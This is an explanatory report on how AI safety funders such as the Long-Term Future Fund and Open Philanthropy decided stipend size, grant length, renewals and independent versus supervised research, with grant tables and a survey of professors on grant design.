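Habryka's second principle was that self-employed people should receive about 20% to 40% more, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes, administration and other costs that an employer often covers. For a job that pays $150,000 in industry, the 30% discount gives $105,000, and the addition raises this to between $126,000 and $147,000, or 84% to 98% of the industry salary. On paper, the addition therefore offsets about half to nearly all of the discount.

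The grantee is still worse off than the employee because the extra money covers costs that the employee doesn't have. By Habryka's figures, a self-employed person would need $180,000 to $210,000 to live as well as someone with a $150,000 salary. A grantee with both adjustments lives about as well as an employee on $105,000. Without the addition, a $105,000 grant is worth as much as a salary of $75,000 to $87,500, or 50% to 58% of the industry figure.

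It isn't clear how often grantees got extra money to make up for the lack of benefits. Parikh mentioned the lack of benefits to explain why the grants were so large, but his procedure has no step that adds money for it. He also said managers sometimes disagreed about how much to give, so whether a grantee got the extra money may have depended on who handled the application.

Habryka set out both principles to explain Alexander Turner's $220,000 grant, but he didn't publish the industry salary he had in mind. The grant corresponds to a salary of about $314,000 if only the discount is applied, or between $224,000 and $262,000 if both principles are.

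### What counts as similar work?

The rule is easiest to apply to a software engineer, whose pay a manager can look up. It is much harder to apply to someone like Vanessa Kosoy, because few companies hire people to do her kind of mathematical theory. Even for a newcomer who is good at machine learning, the manager must decide whether to compare them with an engineer earning $150,000 or a researcher at an AI company earning $400,000. The stipend would be $105,000 if compared with the engineer and $280,000 if compared with the researcher.

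Anyone who turned down a $400,000 job for one of the grants in the April 2023 payout table took a pay cut of much more than 30%, since no individual in the table received a stipend as high as $280,000 a year. The LTFF could have based its grants on academic salaries instead, which would often have been cheaper. But universities also offer prestige and, to some people, a permanent post, and the fund could offer neither.

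Managers were reluctant to raise low requests, so the size of a grant depended heavily on what the applicant asked for. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked for a stipend of $71,000 for a year. Zhang and colleagues thought this was substantially less than he could have earned elsewhere, and less than others with his combination of skills were earning. The managers gave him the $71,000 and counted the low cost in the grant's favour. That was a sensible use of donors' money, but it also means that applicants who asked for little could end up well below the 70% that the fund thought fair.

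### What grantees received per month

Many entries in the April 2023 payout table include a length, which makes it possible to work out a monthly rate.

| Grantee and work | Amount | Length | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Turner, shard theory and interpretability | $220,000 | 12 months | $18,330 |
| John Wentworth, applications of his theory of natural abstraction | $180,000 | 12 months | $15,000 |
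| Nicholas Kees Dupuis, using language models for alignment research | $120,000 | 12 months | $10,000 |
| Joseph Bloom, decision transformers | $50,000 | 6 months | $8,330 |
| Arun Jose, independent research and study | $15,478 | 4 months | $3,870 |
| Iván Godoy, training and alignment research | $6,000 | 6 months | $1,000 |

Turner's rate is about eighteen times Godoy's. Location probably explains much of the gap, because Godoy planned to start a research group in Buenos Aires. Under the 70% rule, his $1,000 a month corresponds to a local industry salary of about $17,000 a year. The manager may have estimated that salary, or Godoy may have asked for less than the rule allowed. Seniority matters too. Turner and Wentworth had already produced substantial research, while Jose was still spending part of his time studying.

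In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund published a list of fictional grants that its managers had made by blending real applications. The list includes a one-year stipend of $55,000 for a highly recommended theoretical computer scientist in an area with a low cost of living, and one of $120,000 for a researcher with a doctorate in machine learning. Location is only part of the difference, because the second person's field is more valuable to companies. The list also includes a physics PhD student moving into AI safety at under $1,900 a month and a recent master's graduate in machine learning at about $8,300 a month.

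The spread is much narrower among people at the same stage. Seven grants in the April 2023 table went to people continuing their work after MATS. If the one team split its grant equally, each of the ten people received between about $6,700 and $8,300 a month, or $80,000 to $100,000 a year. By the 70% rule, this corresponds to industry salaries of roughly $114,000 to $143,000. The managers may have had a roughly standard rate for these applicants, or the applicants may have told each other what to ask for.

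Part-time work should lower the monthly rate, but the table rarely mentions hours. Magdalena Wache received $62,040 for nine months of part-time research, or almost $6,900 a month. Nobody can compare this with a full-time stipend without knowing how many hours she worked. A fictional grant from 2024 pays only $6,000 to someone with a full-time job in industry who will do the research at weekends.

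Some grants also cover costs other than living expenses. Miles's grant was $121,575, or more than $10,000 a month, but about $50,000 of it was for contractors and other expenses. His own stipend was about $5,900 a month. Of the $99,330 for Alignment Ecosystem Development, $66,000 was for stipends, which paid for the equivalent of 1.25 full-time workers at $52,800 per full-time post. The April 2023 table doesn't separate these costs. For example, Darryl Wright's $150,000 covers a year's stipend, travel and equipment.

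A low rate can also mean that someone else is paying part of the stipend. Kosoy's $100,000 for two years looks like about $4,200 a month in the table, but Habryka's write-up shows that the grant covered only half her stipend, so she had about $8,300 a month in all. Most grants have no write-up that would reveal a second funder.

The table also omits how much grantees asked for and how much the managers thought those grantees could earn in industry, so outsiders can't check how closely the managers followed the 70% rule. The totals also need some care, because the same payout report gives $54,543 in a write-up and $72,000 in the table for one retreat for alignment researchers.

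### Average grants

The average LTFF grant was much smaller than a year's stipend for most of the people above.

| Period | Grants | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 to spring 2021 | 27 | $1.65M | about $61,000 |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16M | about $37,000 |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36M | about $38,000 |

The first row comes from the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* payout report, and the others come from its two later reports. The average grant over the fund's whole history was roughly $42,000.

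These averages are a poor guide to what an individual could expect, because they mix stipends with grants to organisations and very small payments. The 327 grants include $401,537 for an AI governance group and $745 to help someone take part in a course. A reader of the August 2023 list calculated that 5% of the fund's grants were below about $2,000 and 5% were above about $169,000. The averages also count a two-month stipend and a two-year stipend as one grant each.

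The fund seems to have dealt with its shortage of money mostly by raising its standards and rejecting more applicants. It went from about 20 grants a month in the second period to about 13 in the third, while the average size hardly changed. If the managers had mainly cut stipends, the average would probably have fallen. A change in the mix of grants could have hidden some cuts, but Logan Smith's stipend, at least, stayed at $40,000 for every six months.

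### How other funders think about size

Lightcone Infrastructure invited requests from $5,000 to $5 million for Lightspeed Grants, although the planned budget for the whole round was $5 million. Habryka gave examples of earlier grants from other funds that he considered particularly good, including $23,544 for Daniel Filan to make 12 episodes of a podcast about alignment research, $82,000 for a year of Miles's work and $524,000 for the Fund for Alignment Research.

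Lightspeed's announcement had no pay formula. Under the S-process, grant size depended on what the extra money would achieve compared with other projects, while the LTFF started from what the person could earn elsewhere. The two methods can lead to quite different grants for a researcher who could earn a lot in industry but whose project evaluators find only moderately promising. The published Lightspeed table doesn't include grant lengths, so we can't tell from it whether Lightspeed paid researchers better than the LTFF did.

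The top grants that Manifund lists for several of its regrantors in 2025 and 2026 range from about $5,000 to $100,000. Recipients include Apart Research and Lyptus Research, which received $100,000 in bridge funding. Many of these grants went to organisations and programmes, so they are weak evidence about individual stipends.

We can learn even less about pay from Open Philanthropy's grants, because the institutions that receive most of the money set their own salaries. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the LTFF's successor, which aims to make grants smaller than many institutional funders will make. Lundin writes there that a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens. He expects grants above $300,000 to be rare and doesn't plan to make any above about $1 million.

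### Should stipends be lower?

FTX's collapse made Habryka reconsider how much grantees should earn. He wrote in 2023 that a great many good projects could no longer afford to operate at their old stipends. He found it plausible that funders should cut stipends substantially and accept losing "a bunch of talent", because the field would then cope better with sudden losses of funding. But he was very unsure. Growing public concern about AI might bring in more funding and make cuts unnecessary. It might also bring in more researchers, whose competition for places would lower pay anyway, which he would have welcomed too.

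In his appendix, Parikh argues against cutting stipends. He thought LTFF grants probably already paid less than established AI safety organisations, and that further cuts would send some grantees to industry.

Suppose a fund has $1.05 million, and every applicant could earn $150,000 in industry. At 70% of industry pay, it can support ten people for a year. At 50%, or $75,000 each, it can support fourteen people for a year, or the original ten for almost 17 months. The lower rate looks clearly better if everyone accepts it, but applicants with the best offers elsewhere are the most likely to refuse, and the extra grants go to people the fund would otherwise have turned down. If one of the people who leaves would have done more useful research than all the newcomers combined, the fund gets less useful research at the lower rate.

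This is a serious worry for a fund that relies on a few large successes. It would matter less if the best alignment researchers cared little about money, or if companies paid most for skills that have little to do with alignment. Funders would need to know who refused a stipend because of its size and what they did instead, but the payout reports don't include this.

Low pay also changes who can apply. *Public service announcement*, a charity incubator's explanation of its new staff pay policy, argues that low, flat salaries select partly for people with savings, family money or a higher-earning partner. The incubator had also heard of financial strain, sometimes serious, among founders who had set their own salaries by its example. The argument was about charity staff, but it probably applies more strongly to independent researchers, who must pay for their own insurance and may have no income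 between grants. A low stipend may deter some people who only want easy money, but it will also keep out committed researchers with children or debts.

The Long-Term Future Fund doesn't appear to have made deep cuts. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which it had published by December 2024, describes another set of fictional grants close to its funding bar. One pays an independent AI safety researcher $60,000 for six months, or $10,000 a month. Another pays three people a total of $65,000 for three months each, or about $7,200 per person per month. Both rates are well within the range of the real grants from 2022 and 2023. A reader asked whether applicants this close to the bar could get funded by asking for 10% to 25% less. Fund managers considered cost when rating applications, so a smaller request ought to have helped, but applicants couldn't know by how much.

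Industry pay has since risen enough to make any fixed percentage hard to sustain. *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (Schneier, 2026) cites a report that Meta offered one AI researcher $250 million over four years. Under the LTFF's 70% rule, a year's stipend for that person would be almost $44 million, more than the fund gave away in its entire existence. Very few people get such offers, and no fund manager would try to match one. But the article also describes a sharp rise in university researchers moving to industry, especially young and highly cited ones, whom alignment funders would like to attract. As salaries rise, keeping the 70% rule makes each grant more expensive, while holding stipends steady means grantees take a larger pay cut.

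The main announcements from 2026 don't address this problem. Parikh announced the Long-Term Future Fund's closure in *Closing the LTFF* without replacing the rule, and Lundin's plans for the fund's successor cover the size of whole grants but not personal pay. Habryka, who was very unsure about stipends in 2023, set no level for them in *Lightcone Commons* either. Funders and evaluators in Lightcone Commons each decide how much a project should get, so two of them could value the same researcher's time quite differently.

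## How long should a grant last, and what should follow it?

Most LTFF research stipends last a year or less. In Bergal and colleagues' payout table, about 60 of the grants approved between January 2022 and March 2023 for technical AI safety research or study have a stated length. A little over a third of them lasted six months, and just under a quarter lasted a year. Apart from grants to PhD students, only two ran longer than a year. John Burden received $209,501 for two years of work on the risks of large foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind most AI products. Zhengbo Xiang received $30,000 for 18 months of work on corrigibility, the property that lets people correct an AI system or shut it down. Vanessa Kosoy's two-year grant followed in April 2023. A few grants were much shorter, such as the $8,000 Liam Carroll received to spend six weeks explaining a mathematical theory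 of learning to computer scientists.

Open Philanthropy's programme for individuals also pays mostly for short periods. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* invites applications for degrees, unpaid internships, independent study and time to explore a new career. Its examples include a software engineer seeking three months to earn security certificates, a recent physics PhD seeking six months to study machine learning, and a professor seeking a year's sabbatical. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* puts the programme's grants for 2022 to 2024 at $6.7 million. Mathieu Putz, who worked on the team that made them, wrote that most covered less than a year, with PhDs the main exception.

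### Why funders prefer short grants

A funder knows little about a newcomer and can learn a lot from a few months of their work. In July 2022 the LTFF gave Amrita Nair $1,000 for three months of study to find out whether alignment suited her. Seven months later it gave her $5,000 for another three months to work on an experiment that Evan Hubinger had proposed. Max Kaufmann planned to spend a year on research to test his fit. The LTFF gave him $20,000 for four months in November 2022 and $45,000 for nine months the following March. Together the two grants covered slightly more than the year at $5,000 a month, but the fund could have stopped after the first four months.

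Short first grants let a fund try more people for the same money. Suppose one applicant in ten will turn out to be excellent, and a year's stipend costs $100,000. With $2 million, a fund can support ten people for two years and expect one to be excellent. Or it can support people for six months each and renew one in five of them for another 18 months. The first grant costs $50,000 per person and the renewals add an average of $30,000, so the fund can try 25 people and expect two or three to be excellent. The second plan supports more excellent researchers for the full two years if the fund renews more than 40% of them, compared with the 20% it would renew by choosing at random.

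So the fund's judgement has to be about twice as good as chance, which doesn't sound too demanding. But the example assumes that the fund can find 15 more equally promising applicants, that six months is long enough to show who is excellent, and that people do the same work on a short grant as on a long one. Supporters of longer grants dispute the last two assumptions.

Short grants can also help people find jobs. Adam Gleave, one of the LTFF's managers, said in a public question session in December 2020 that most employers are rightly cautious about whom they hire. Firing someone is bad for morale, and internships and trial periods take up a lot of supervisors' time, so employers often don't hire a person who might do very well or very badly. A grant gives that person time to build a portfolio, which makes them less risky to hire.

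Linda Linsefors, who took part in the session, replied that AI safety organisations had too few openings for everyone who wanted to help, and that entry-level jobs were so competitive that a rejection was only weak evidence against an applicant. Bergal agreed, and said this was one reason she was excited about funding independent work. Gleave largely agreed, saying he often saw extremely talented people rejected by AI PhD programmes that he was sure would have accepted them a few years earlier. He was happy for the LTFF to provide "bridge" funding for people who would probably be good enough for a job within the next few years. But covering a few years takes several six-month grants, and the funding could stop at each renewal.

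### One-off grants at Open Philanthropy

Putz gave the clearest public account of what Open Philanthropy expected to happen after a grant. He was a program associate there and had earlier co-founded ARENA, according to his Manifund profile. In a LessWrong discussion before the organisation changed its name in November 2025, he wrote that these grants were one-off by default. He had the impression that most grantees understood this, since most didn't reapply. Staff sometimes explicitly told grantees doing independent research that a renewal was unlikely. He thought short grants were reasonable, especially as people knew the terms when they accepted, and guessed that most grantees could find paid positions in less than a year.

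That guess is the main support for the policy, and Putz gave no figures for it. He worked with these grantees, so he was in a good position to guess. But the programme also pays people who are moving into policy, biosecurity or information security, where there may be more jobs than in alignment research, and a paid position isn't necessarily a research position. An independent researcher could therefore have to search much longer than the typical grantee Putz had in mind.

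Bryce Cai, one of four past recipients Coefficient Giving describes, is an example of the policy working as intended. Cai had co-founded a biology software start-up and received a grant for three to six months to move into technical AI safety. He planned to work through introductory projects, but SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered him an internship. With Coefficient Giving's support, he dropped the original plan and took the internship, where he built a test of how well AI agents can use computational tools to design proteins. This led to a full-time job at SecureBio, where he works on evaluations and safeguards against biological risks. He estimates that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant.

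Cecil Abungu received two grants. The first, in early 2020, gave him a year to move from constitutional law into research on AI governance. The second, in late 2021, supported his PhD at Cambridge, so it paid for a new stage of his career rather than more time on the same project. Coefficient Giving presumably chose the four grantees because their stories went well, so we can't use their cases to estimate how often a short grant leads to a job.

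### When the LTFF renewed a grant

The LTFF was more open to renewals. Gleave said in 2020 that the fund was happy to renew a grant if the person had made strong progress and independent work was still their best option. He gave two examples from the latest round, Robert Miles and Joe Collman, both of whom the fund had first supported in 2019. He expected most grants not to lead to renewals, because many paid for a career change or a single project.

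He also said that the bar for a renewal tended to be higher. Because the fund used hits-based giving, it would support a newcomer whose project would probably fail. By the time the person reapplied, the managers had seen some results, and they didn't want to pay for more of something that clearly wasn't working. First-time applicants benefit from the fund's uncertainty about them, because someone who might be brilliant is a better bet than someone the managers already know to be fairly good. After six months of fairly good work, a grantee may look less attractive than a stranger with no record.

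This policy makes sense for a fund looking for a few exceptional people, but it is hard on a competent researcher, who can do everything they promised and still lose their income. Some lines of work continued under the policy. Lucius Bushnaq and two colleagues received $125,000 in May 2022 to study why neural networks develop separate parts with separate functions. In January 2023, Bushnaq received another $72,560 for two people to spend six months looking for a mathematical description of this separation.

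The LTFF required every grantee to report how they had spent the money, but its managers evaluated someone's past work in detail only if that person applied again. They reviewed other grants informally, focusing on those that had been controversial or had gone especially well or badly. Many grants were too small to justify more. A funder that doesn't offer renewals avoids the work of detailed reviews, but it loses a regular chance to find out whether it chose well.

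The managers had no good answer for people the fund wouldn't support indefinitely. A participant asked whether most grantees had a solid plan for when their money ran out. Habryka said he was worried about this too. He liked the idea of the LTFF as an early investor, with other funders taking over later, and was trying to get better at predicting which projects those funders would support. Gleave said the fund sometimes passed applications to other funders if the applicant agreed, but had no systematic way of helping. He suggested something like the "demo days" where start-ups pitch to investors, but wasn't sure there were enough funders to attend.

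### Why a researcher might need longer

The same participant valued the LTFF because it freed people from having to please universities, established organisations or a mass audience. They worried that if the fund didn't provide a lasting income, people would go back to safer work. Someone with two months of money left has a reason to choose a project that will impress the next funder or employer, even if a riskier one would be more useful.

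Repeated applications also take up research time. A person on six-month grants needs three renewals to work for two years. Decisions could be slow. In 2023 the LTFF promised an answer within eight weeks, so a cautious grantee would apply at the end of the fourth month. The managers would then have only four months of work to judge, and the grantee may have spent some of that time reading. A short grant limits the fund's loss if the person does poor work, but it makes the fund more likely to drop someone who would have done well.

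How much this matters depends on how long newcomers take to do useful work. In the discussion where Putz described his programme, an alignment researcher who had received early-career funding wrote that he had spent too long looking for new ideas while he still misunderstood what makes alignment difficult. Another participant, who wanted funders to support very young people, didn't expect a grant to an 18-year-old to produce results in less than four years. If they are right, a six-month test mainly measures how fast someone learns and how well they write, which are only part of what makes a good researcher.

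*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on the experience of 13 people with an average of 15 years in fields such as technology, law and policy. They described entering AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made. The group is small, and many of them weren't trying to become researchers. Still, if people with established careers find the move so hard, it would be surprising if most beginners could complete it in six months.

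One participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed that funders let each established alignment researcher choose about five newcomers to be supported for two years each. The newcomers would get a little mentorship and have to produce few results, and their support could be extended if their thinking was developing well. This would leave the decision with people who understand the research and give them much more than four months of work to judge. But each mistaken choice would cost two years' pay, and newcomers who didn't know an established researcher would have little chance of being chosen. The participant also believed that alignment is too hard for this funding to achieve much, and that the money would be better spent on delaying the most advanced AI.

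In that discussion, Habryka advised people not to quit a job for a promise of one year's funding from Open Philanthropy. Career changes usually take longer than a year, he wrote, and funding for a second year might depend on whether the grantee's work suited the politics or public image of Open Philanthropy and its donors. He advised people to negotiate for two or three years, or to find another funder who would cover a further year or two if necessary. He also said they should largely discount any assurance from staff about future grants or an exit grant, a final payment that gives someone time to find other work. He thought the same applied to most funders, but that people trusted Open Philanthropy's assurances more than they should.

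Habryka wasn't neutral, since Open Philanthropy had stopped supporting his own organisation's work, and he described some of his claims about its motives as speculation. When another participant asked for examples unrelated to his organisation, he said Open Philanthropy had withdrawn from research on the moral status of AI systems and on wild animal suffering. But his advice doesn't depend on his being right about the motives, because someone halfway through a career change will be in trouble even if the funder changed its priorities for good reasons.

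After Putz replied that the grants were one-off and that grantees knew this, Habryka accepted that short grants were reasonable in many cases. He still thought few organisations had the money to hire people for good work, though he saw a decent chance of this changing within a year or two. He feared that people without savings or secure funding would be drawn to the large, well-paying AI companies before they had time to decide what was worth doing, so he wanted people to choose paths that left them some slack. He believed, from talking to Open Philanthropy staff, that they also thought it sensible for applicants to ask for longer grants.

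Their main disagreement was about the job market. If Putz was right that most people find paid work within a year, a second year of funding would mostly go to people who no longer need it. If Habryka was right that there were few suitable jobs, the one-off grant would end after the grantee had left their old career but before they had found a new one.

### Do longer grants make researchers bolder?

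Some evidence on this comes from universities. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) report two thought experiments with 4,175 professors from about 150 of the largest American research institutions. Each professor imagined receiving a grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, with the size and length chosen at random. They then picked the two most important changes the grant would let them make, from a list of five: taking more risks, working faster, moving in new directions, expanding current projects and making results more reliable.

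Myers and Tham found that, on average, longer grants had no clear effect on how many professors chose to take more risks. But the effect depended on whether the professors had tenure, a permanent post from which a university can rarely dismiss them. The effect of doubling a grant's length on risk-taking was about 7 percentage points greater for tenured professors than for untenured ones (about 10 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of length). Each doubling also made professors in general less concerned with speed, by about 4 points.

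These effects are small. Myers and Tham calculate that a realistic change, such as extending a grant by 15% to 30%, would shift the share of professors choosing a given strategy by one or two percentage points. They conclude that the design of a grant probably matters more for who applies than for how recipients work.

In the second experiment, professors compared a shorter grant with a longer one and said how much money the longer one would have to provide to make the two equally attractive. Myers and Tham assumed that the value of a grant is proportional to *A*^γ × *D*^(1−γ), where *A* is the amount, *D* is the length and γ is the weight on money. They estimated γ at about 0.77, which means that doubling the money makes a grant about 70% more valuable to a professor, while doubling the length adds only about 17%. The average professor would give up roughly $57,000, about 7% of the average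 grant in the experiment, to make a grant one year longer.

This finding doesn't show that alignment researchers care little about the length of their grants, because the professors in the survey earned an average of about $157,000 a year, and only about $25,000 of that depended on grants. For them, a longer grant meant more time to spend the same research budget. An independent researcher who received $50,000 over 12 months instead of six would have half as much to live on a month. For someone on a stipend, a longer grant is useful mainly because it comes with more money.

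The result about tenure is harder to interpret. Independent researchers have even less job security than untenured professors, which suggests that a longer grant wouldn't make them much bolder. But Myers and Tham offer a possible explanation for the untenured professors that may not apply to independent researchers. Universities decide on tenure on a timetable that a longer grant doesn't change, whereas an independent researcher's next big assessment usually comes when the grant ends, so a longer grant postpones it. If untenured professors avoid risks because of the tenure timetable, independent researchers could respond to longer grants more as tenured professors do. If the cause is instead the lack of a secure income, another year of funding would probably change little for independent researchers.

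The experiment can't settle this, because it included nobody who lived entirely on grants, and its shortest grant was as long as those the LTFF makes only in rare cases. Going from six months to two years is also a far bigger change than an extension of 15% to 30%. The answers were hypothetical, and only 3.3% of the professors Myers and Tham contacted completed the survey, although those who did had similar publications and funding to those who didn't.

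### What happens when the fund runs short

The LTFF's shortage of money in 2023 showed the risk of short grants. That summer, the fund put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants its managers had judged to be above its funding bar. Bergal expected to make several of these grants after the fund had raised more money, but she warned that the bar would vary more from then on and depend more on individual donations. A researcher's chance of a renewal could now change sharply from one month to the next, even if their work stayed equally good.

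Joseph Bloom's six-month stipend, which the LTFF approved in February 2023, would have run out at about this time. He had found some other funding by then, but someone with the same grant and no other funder would have had to reapply during the squeeze, just before the bar peaked. A two-year grant from the same month would have lasted until early 2025, long after the bar had come back down.

Longer grants don't remove this risk, because someone still goes without when money is short. Suppose a fund can spend $1 million a month and pays stipends of $100,000 a year. It can start 20 people a month on six-month grants, or five a month on two-year grants. With two-year grants, current researchers keep their funding in a bad year because the fund has already committed it, but more newcomers never get a first grant. Six-month grants let the fund try many more people and stop paying them quickly,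 so the researchers bear most of the risk of a shortage.

An exit grant would share that risk more evenly. For someone on $100,000 a year, three months' notice would cost the fund $25,000, half as much as another six-month grant. The researcher could then finish a project and look for work without guessing months in advance whether the grant would be renewed. It would most help researchers whose work was good but not outstanding, since they are the most likely to miss the higher bar for a renewal.

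Coefficient Giving's page for applicants, updated in May 2026, contains no such promise. It doesn't mention renewals or exit grants, and apart from degrees and postdocs, its examples last a year or less. The LTFF's closure in August 2026 also means researchers who relied on its renewals must apply to funders who may never have evaluated their work.

Some researchers could get money from outside the field. In the 2020 question session, Gavin Taylor, a board member of a virtual research institute called IGDORE, said that such institutes let independent researchers apply to academic funding agencies and can formally employ them to provide health cover or welfare benefits. He warned that getting academic funding might still be quite difficult for anyone without a PhD or publications, which describes many early-career grantees. Steven Byrnes worked out the costs for his own project in the United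 States and found that he would probably be better off financially taking a grant directly and buying his own insurance. He thought joining an institute could still be worthwhile for someone who wanted to avoid the paperwork.

The second funder Habryka suggests may add little security if both grants cover the same months. Coefficient Giving asks its grantees to report any other income they receive during the grant, including other grants, and may change the amount or length of its own grant in response. A researcher who wants two years of security would therefore do better to ask the second funder for money that starts when the first grant ends.

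## Should a grantee work alone, and how much supervision is needed?

"Supervision" can mean mentorship, which improves the research, or accountability, which lets the funder find out whether it spent its money well. A good manager provides both. The manager suggests problems, catches mistakes and advises when to drop an idea, and also tells the employer whether the researcher is doing the job. A grantee can have one without the other. Weekly conversations with an expert can greatly improve a project without the funder ever hearing about them, and a funder can demand monthly reports from someone who has nobody to ask for advice.

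In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent alignment research. Shimi was new to the field, having done his PhD on distributed computing. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was mentoring him informally for only about an hour a week. Adam Gleave wrote in the fund's May 2021 report that this helped to provide accountability and an independent perspective. Hubinger was also a guest manager at the fund, so the fund could easily have learned how Shimi was getting on, though Hubinger took no part in the grant decision.

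If a mentor might later advise the fund on a renewal, the grantee has a reason to keep quiet about confusion and failed attempts. Research involves a lot of both, and a mentor can help only if they hear about them.

### Can people do good research on their own?

Gleave was wary of most long-term independent research because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation. In the LTFF's 2020 question session, he said he would still fund it, but wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. Shimi had a reasonable case because the pandemic had made it harder to find a position at an organisation, which he hoped to do eventually, and his PhD suggested that he could make progress with little oversight. Gleave liked such grants as a bridge to a job, but he didn't want a large share of the field to stay independent for long, since he saw huge advantages in an organisation's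 structure and mentorship. If organisations were growing too slowly, he preferred to help them grow faster.

In the same report, Daniel Eth, another guest manager, recommended $80,401 for Tegan McCaslin, who was studying what biological evolution suggests about the development of AI. This was her third LTFF grant for independent work. His biggest worry about anyone in her position was that their research would lose touch with the field's concerns. Independent researchers also get little feedback on their projects or skills, and their work spreads less easily because they have no colleagues to pass it around. Eth thought McCaslin's work was still relevant but had fewer readers than it deserved, and he suggested that she post unfinished work more widely.

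Posting work helps only if knowledgeable people respond. Oliver Habryka reviewed the output of AI Safety Camp, where people test their fit for AI safety research. Everyone at the second camp had produced something, such as a paper or code, but he saw no sign that any alignment researcher had commented on it. He thought this might be because much of it was in formats that take a long time to read. His biggest concern about the camps was that participants got too little feedback and mentorship.

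Asya Bergal was more enthusiastic about independent work, partly because entry-level jobs were so scarce. Gleave largely agreed that jobs were scarce, so they seem to have disagreed less about how well people work alone than about whether funders should respond by paying individuals or helping organisations expand.

Other managers supported independent work because they distrusted the incentives in established organisations, especially universities. Habryka regretted the formal, academic style of Alexander Turner's earlier work on why AI systems might seek power, because it had led people to overestimate the strength of the results. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, he added that Turner seemed to regret this too, and that he had often seen the same problem in academic work meant to make the field look legitimate. Eth thought many academics would dismiss McCaslin's questions as too speculative.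 Linchuan Zhang liked that an anonymous grantee studying the security of new biotechnology could work discreetly, which is hard for academics under pressure to publish.

Independent researchers can still get some of what universities offer. Zhang and colleagues describe a $40,000 grant to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid, which paid for outside writers to help turn research they had published on LessWrong, about steering language models, into academic papers. The managers hoped that academic criticism would make the work more rigorous, and that the writers could do most of the conversion so that it took little of senior alignment researchers' time.

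The case for working alone is weaker when a mistake could hurt other people. Zhang considered the biotechnology researcher well connected, and wrote that a lack of connections would have been a major concern in independent work on threats. Caleb Parikh was generally sceptical of people who do policy-related work without first holding a lower-stakes job in the area. He still recommended $98,000 for Jeffrey Ladish to start an organisation that would explain AI and cybersecurity risks to the public and to government, partly because Ladish was developing his plans with more experienced policy professionals.

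### A trap for some people

After the May 2021 report, a commenter on the EA Forum described the LTFF as sceptical of independent researchers. Habryka replied that this was wrong, and that he knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many. He believed that independent research would produce many great things, but that for certain people it was a big trap that could waste their talent and give them some pretty bad experiences. He didn't explain in that exchange how a fund could recognise these people in advance, so the warning is hard for a manager to apply.

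The critic answered that the same argument counts more strongly against graduate school, which lasts five to ten times as long. Habryka said he was even more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research. But he didn't think the risk rose in proportion to the time, since many people quit a PhD that doesn't suit them. He thought there was no great default path for someone who wanted to work on the long-term future. The critic suggested that the fund remind grantees they can stop at any time and return the rest of the money. Habryka thought the fund had done this a few times but wasn't sure.

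That reminder would take almost no effort, and it addresses a difference between independent research and a PhD. A struggling PhD student has an adviser and other students who may notice, but an independent researcher may have to recognize the problem alone, while feeling obliged to continue because they are living on the grant.

### Did the founders of the field have mentors?

In the 2020 session, Gleave said he could become more excited about long-term independent research if independent researchers formed flourishing communities. He thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, already helped, but that working independently was still much worse than working for an organisation, especially for someone who might later want a conventional career.

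Another participant, who was helping to build such a community, claimed that there was already a proof of concept, since the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had no AI safety mentors and less support than independent researchers had in 2020. This participant saw an organisation as, in a way, just a settled collaboration between people who used to be independent.

This shows that someone can start a research organisation without a mentor in the field, but not how often people manage it. The founders are visible because they succeeded, and nobody in the discussion knew how many people had tried. If ten out of 20 had succeeded, working without a mentor would look fairly safe, but if it were ten out of 500, it would look very risky. If organisations do grow out of collaborations, the founders also had one another, so their example is better evidence for working without a mentor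 than for working alone.

The founders also had hardly any alignment researchers to learn from when they began, whereas a newcomer in 2020 could at least try to join people who knew the field. Some later founders did have mentors, including Jesse Hoogland and Jessica Rumbelow, who both went through MATS before starting their organisations. But MATS selects strong applicants, who might have done just as well without it.

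The participant also made the more modest argument that most researchers should probably belong to universities or other respected organisations for the sake of the field's reputation, but a minority should be free of the pressures there. They added that fierce competition for jobs leads people to do whatever looks good to employers.

Hubinger had an idea of who might belong to that minority. In 2021 he recommended $35,000 for John Wentworth, an independent researcher whose posts he admired, and four of the fund's six managers gave the grant the maximum score. Hubinger found the project exciting, but wrote that he would have supported it even if he hadn't, because researchers who have shown that they can do good work should have "a sort of tenure" that lets them follow their own ideas. Wentworth had earned this through public writing rather than the years of supervised work that normally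 precede university tenure. The principle does little for early-career grantees, who don't yet have such a record.

### Funding someone while telling them to find a job

Thomas Larsen applied these arguments to a newcomer in 2023, when he recommended a $50,000 grant for Joseph Bloom. Larsen thought that working at an organisation is generally more productive than independent research, and he encouraged Bloom to apply to AI safety organisations. But he thought Bloom would probably not be hired, and that it would then be great to pay him to work independently.

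To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a year of Bloom's work is worth 10 at an organisation, 6 if he works independently and nothing in an unrelated job. If he has a 20% chance of being hired, the expected value of his work is 2 without a grant and 6.8 with one to fall back on, so the grant adds 4.8. Even if the grant made him stop applying, his work would still be worth 6.

If his chance of being hired is 90%, his expected value without a grant is 9. A grant raises this to 9.6 if he keeps applying for jobs, but lowers it to 6 if he stops. So a fund can believe that organisations are much better and still pay people to work independently when jobs are scarce. When jobs are plentiful, the same grant does little good and may do harm. Larsen's encouragement to apply reduced the risk that he would stop, and cost the fund nothing.

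Larsen and Gleave both preferred researchers to work in organisations. Gleave wanted applicants to show that no organisation would suit them, while Larsen urged Bloom to apply to organisations and let employers decide. Larsen's method is kinder to newcomers, who may not know which organisations would take them. Both managers were giving opinions about productivity, and neither cited a comparison of similar people working inside and outside organisations.

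### Paying for a mentor

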